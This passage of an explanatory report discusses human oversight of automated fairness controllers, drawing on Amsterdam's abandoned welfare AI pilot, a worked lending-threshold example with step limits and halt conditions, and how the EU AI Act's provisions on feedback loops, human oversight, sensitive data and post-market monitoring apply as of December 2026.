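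The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and its register lists September 2023 as the system's end date. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) ask whether such programmes can ever be fair. They contrast a supporter who saw the model as progress towards a fairer welfare system with a critic who believed that no technical change could remove the risk to recipients' rights.

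#### What review caught and what it missed

In Amsterdam, people chose the metric, reweighted the data, compared the two models and approved the pilot, rather than leaving the correction to an automated system. The model they reviewed and approved before launch still failed in use, so requiring a person's approval for each retraining would not have prevented the problem.

Measuring the results for real applicants did reveal it. The city had also tracked groups that it had not tried to correct for, and it could abandon a project after years of work. But it acted only after the pilot had finished, so the harm to applicants continued for the full three months. Agreeing in advance on a limit, for example to stop if the gap changed direction, could have ended the trial sooner.

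An automatic controller might have made matters worse. It would have reweighted the data the other way when the gap reversed, even though nobody knew why. Its measurements would also have been out of date, because investigators first had to establish who had been wrongly flagged.

### Dividing the work

Automatic correction is easiest to defend when each change is small, a mistake does little lasting harm and the monitor gets fresh, reliable readings. Within any one system, an operator can divide authority as follows:

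| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to a threshold, bid or ranking | Controller, within fixed limits | They are frequent and easy to reverse |
| Changes beyond those limits | Person, after the controller's proposal | A growing correction may be a sign of a runaway loop |
| Metric and tolerated gap | Person | Different metrics can call for opposite corrections |
| Baseline and time window | Person | A poor baseline can hide harm that the system caused |
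| Groups to monitor | Person | A correction for one group can harm another, as it did parents in Amsterdam |
| Retraining or reweighting | Person, followed by a limited live trial | It can change decisions throughout the population |
| Restarting after a halt | Person | The controller can't establish why it failed |

The reviewer needs information that the controller doesn't use, such as a sample of self-reported group membership, the results from a holdout and the number of people applying. To reduce automation bias, reviewers could write down what they expect from this evidence before they see the controller's reading. The operator should also test reviewers, for example by mixing a few logs with known faults into the real ones and counting how many of the faulty logs they find. This would supply some of the evidence Green asks for.

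The limits also have to work when nobody is available to read an alert, so alerts can't be a controller's only safeguard. Google Play, for example, automated nearly all its German moderation at weekends, and Baumeister and colleagues suggest that differences between languages may reflect a shortage of moderators who speak them.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a lender receives 400 applications a week from each of two groups, and approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. The approval threshold is 0.70 for both groups, and lowering group B's by 0.01 raises its approval rate by 3 percentage points. Assume the law allows separate thresholds, which US credit law ordinarily doesn't for groups defined by race or sex. The limits here are illustrations, and a real lender would have to set its own.

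People at the lender choose demographic parity as the metric and 2 points as the tolerated gap. They then set these rules:

- **Timing:** the controller may act once every four weeks, using only new applications.
- **Evidence:** it acts only if the near end of the confidence interval is above 2 points.
- **Gain:** it aims to remove half of the amount above 2 points.
- **Step limit:** it may lower the threshold by at most 0.01 at a time.
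- **Total limit:** it must keep group B's threshold between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not change group A's.

With 1,600 applicants per group in each reading, and an interval wide enough to allow for 13 readings a year, the margin of error is about 5 points. If chance doesn't affect the readings and there is no data loop, the controller behaves like this:

| Reading | Gap | Near end of interval | Reduction calculated | Reduction made | New threshold |
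|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 points | 10.0 points | 0.0133 | 0.0100 | 0.6900 |
| 2 | 12.0 points | 7.0 points | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.6817 |
| 3 | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.0042 | 0.0017 | 0.6800 |

The step limit restricts the first correction, and the total limit restricts the third. After the third correction, the gap is 9 points, and the lender approves about 24 more people in group B each week than it did at the start. The controller cannot make a larger correction without a person's decision.

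That person might keep the new threshold, extend the range or look for a better model. The range's lower limit was set at 0.68 because, in the credit simulations by Liu and colleagues, a loan lowers a borrower's expected credit score if the chance of repayment is below two-thirds. Extending the range much lower could therefore harm the people it is meant to help, even if the lender's estimates are accurate.

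#### When the controller stops

The lender also sets conditions that halt the controller before it reaches the total limit:

- The whole confidence interval shows a gap in favour of group B.
- Applications from group B fall by 15% from a year earlier, while group A's stay steady.
- In a sample of people who report their own group, the gap differs by more than 5 points from the one calculated with the monitor's labels.
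- More than 5% of recent decisions are missing from the monitor's log.

The first condition would catch a reversal like Amsterdam's. The second is meant to detect people giving up on the lender, which can make the remaining gap look smaller. Only the third directly tests the group labels, so the lender should collect the sample on a fixed schedule, even when the dashboard shows no problem.

After a halt, the system keeps group B's threshold where it is and alerts a named person. If nobody decides within ten working days, the threshold returns to 0.70, the last value that a person approved. If it returned immediately, the lender would reject people it would have approved the day before, perhaps because of a brief fault in the log. The total limit keeps any harm from waiting small.

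This fallback suits a lender whose earlier rule was tolerable. If the earlier rule caused serious harm, the operator needs a different fallback or should suspend the decisions. Sending the cases to staff is a safe fallback only if the operator has measured how staff treat each group.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates several parts of this arrangement. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit and welfare. The law places duties on providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and on deployers, who use it.

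The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through an amending law known as the digital omnibus. The legal text is the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Provision | Subject | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Not yet |
| Article 14 | Human oversight | Not yet |
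| Article 10 | Bias in training data | Not yet |
| Article 4a, replacing Article 10(5) | Sensitive data for bias correction | Yes |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Formally yes, but with little practical reach |

The first three will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026.

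#### Feedback loops

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such loops with appropriate measures. These requirements concern the data loop. The article sets no numerical limit and does not specifically address a correction loop that overshoots or follows a faulty monitor.

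A lending model that retrains itself on its own approvals would clearly fall under this rule. It is less clear whether a fixed model with a moving threshold "continues to learn". Under the article, backup and fail-safe plans may also make a system robust, and a controller's fallback could count as one.

#### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

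Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, but it does require two people to confirm a match in certain uses of remote biometric identification. A controller with narrow limits, a working stop procedure and a capable reviewer therefore seems compatible with the article. Baumeister and colleagues argue that live fairness monitoring can, in principle, help provide the oversight the Act requires.

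Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't name the opposite error, in which people wrongly override a sound decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias. The experiments Green reviews suggest that awareness alone won't be enough. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

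#### Sensitive data

Bias monitoring often requires data that EU privacy law specially protects, such as ethnicity, religion or health. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act would have let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Amendments to the Act replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Both a bank that buys a scoring model and the company that built it can now rely on this permission. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that Article 4a has applied since the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

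The use must be strictly necessary. EU data-protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep this condition, according to the National Law Review. The use is allowed only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The operator must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

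The deletion rule complicates continuous monitoring. To monitor demographic parity, a lender needs only the number of applicants and approvals in each group, so it could delete each person's group label soon after counting it. To monitor equal opportunity, it would have to keep the label until the loan fell due. Article 4a allows the lender to process the data, but it doesn't exempt a group-specific threshold from discrimination law. It also doesn't require deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias.

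#### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. *Chapter IX* describes this as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*.

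Few, if any, systems seem likely to have to comply with Article 72 in December 2026. The EU has postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and the amended Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

A lender that adds a controller to an existing credit model after 2 December 2027 may lose the exemption, because the addition may be a significant change that brings the whole system under the Act. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, which could include a welfare model like Amsterdam's, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not changed.

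EU data-protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green warns that an operator could avoid this restriction by adding a person who merely approves the algorithm's decisions.
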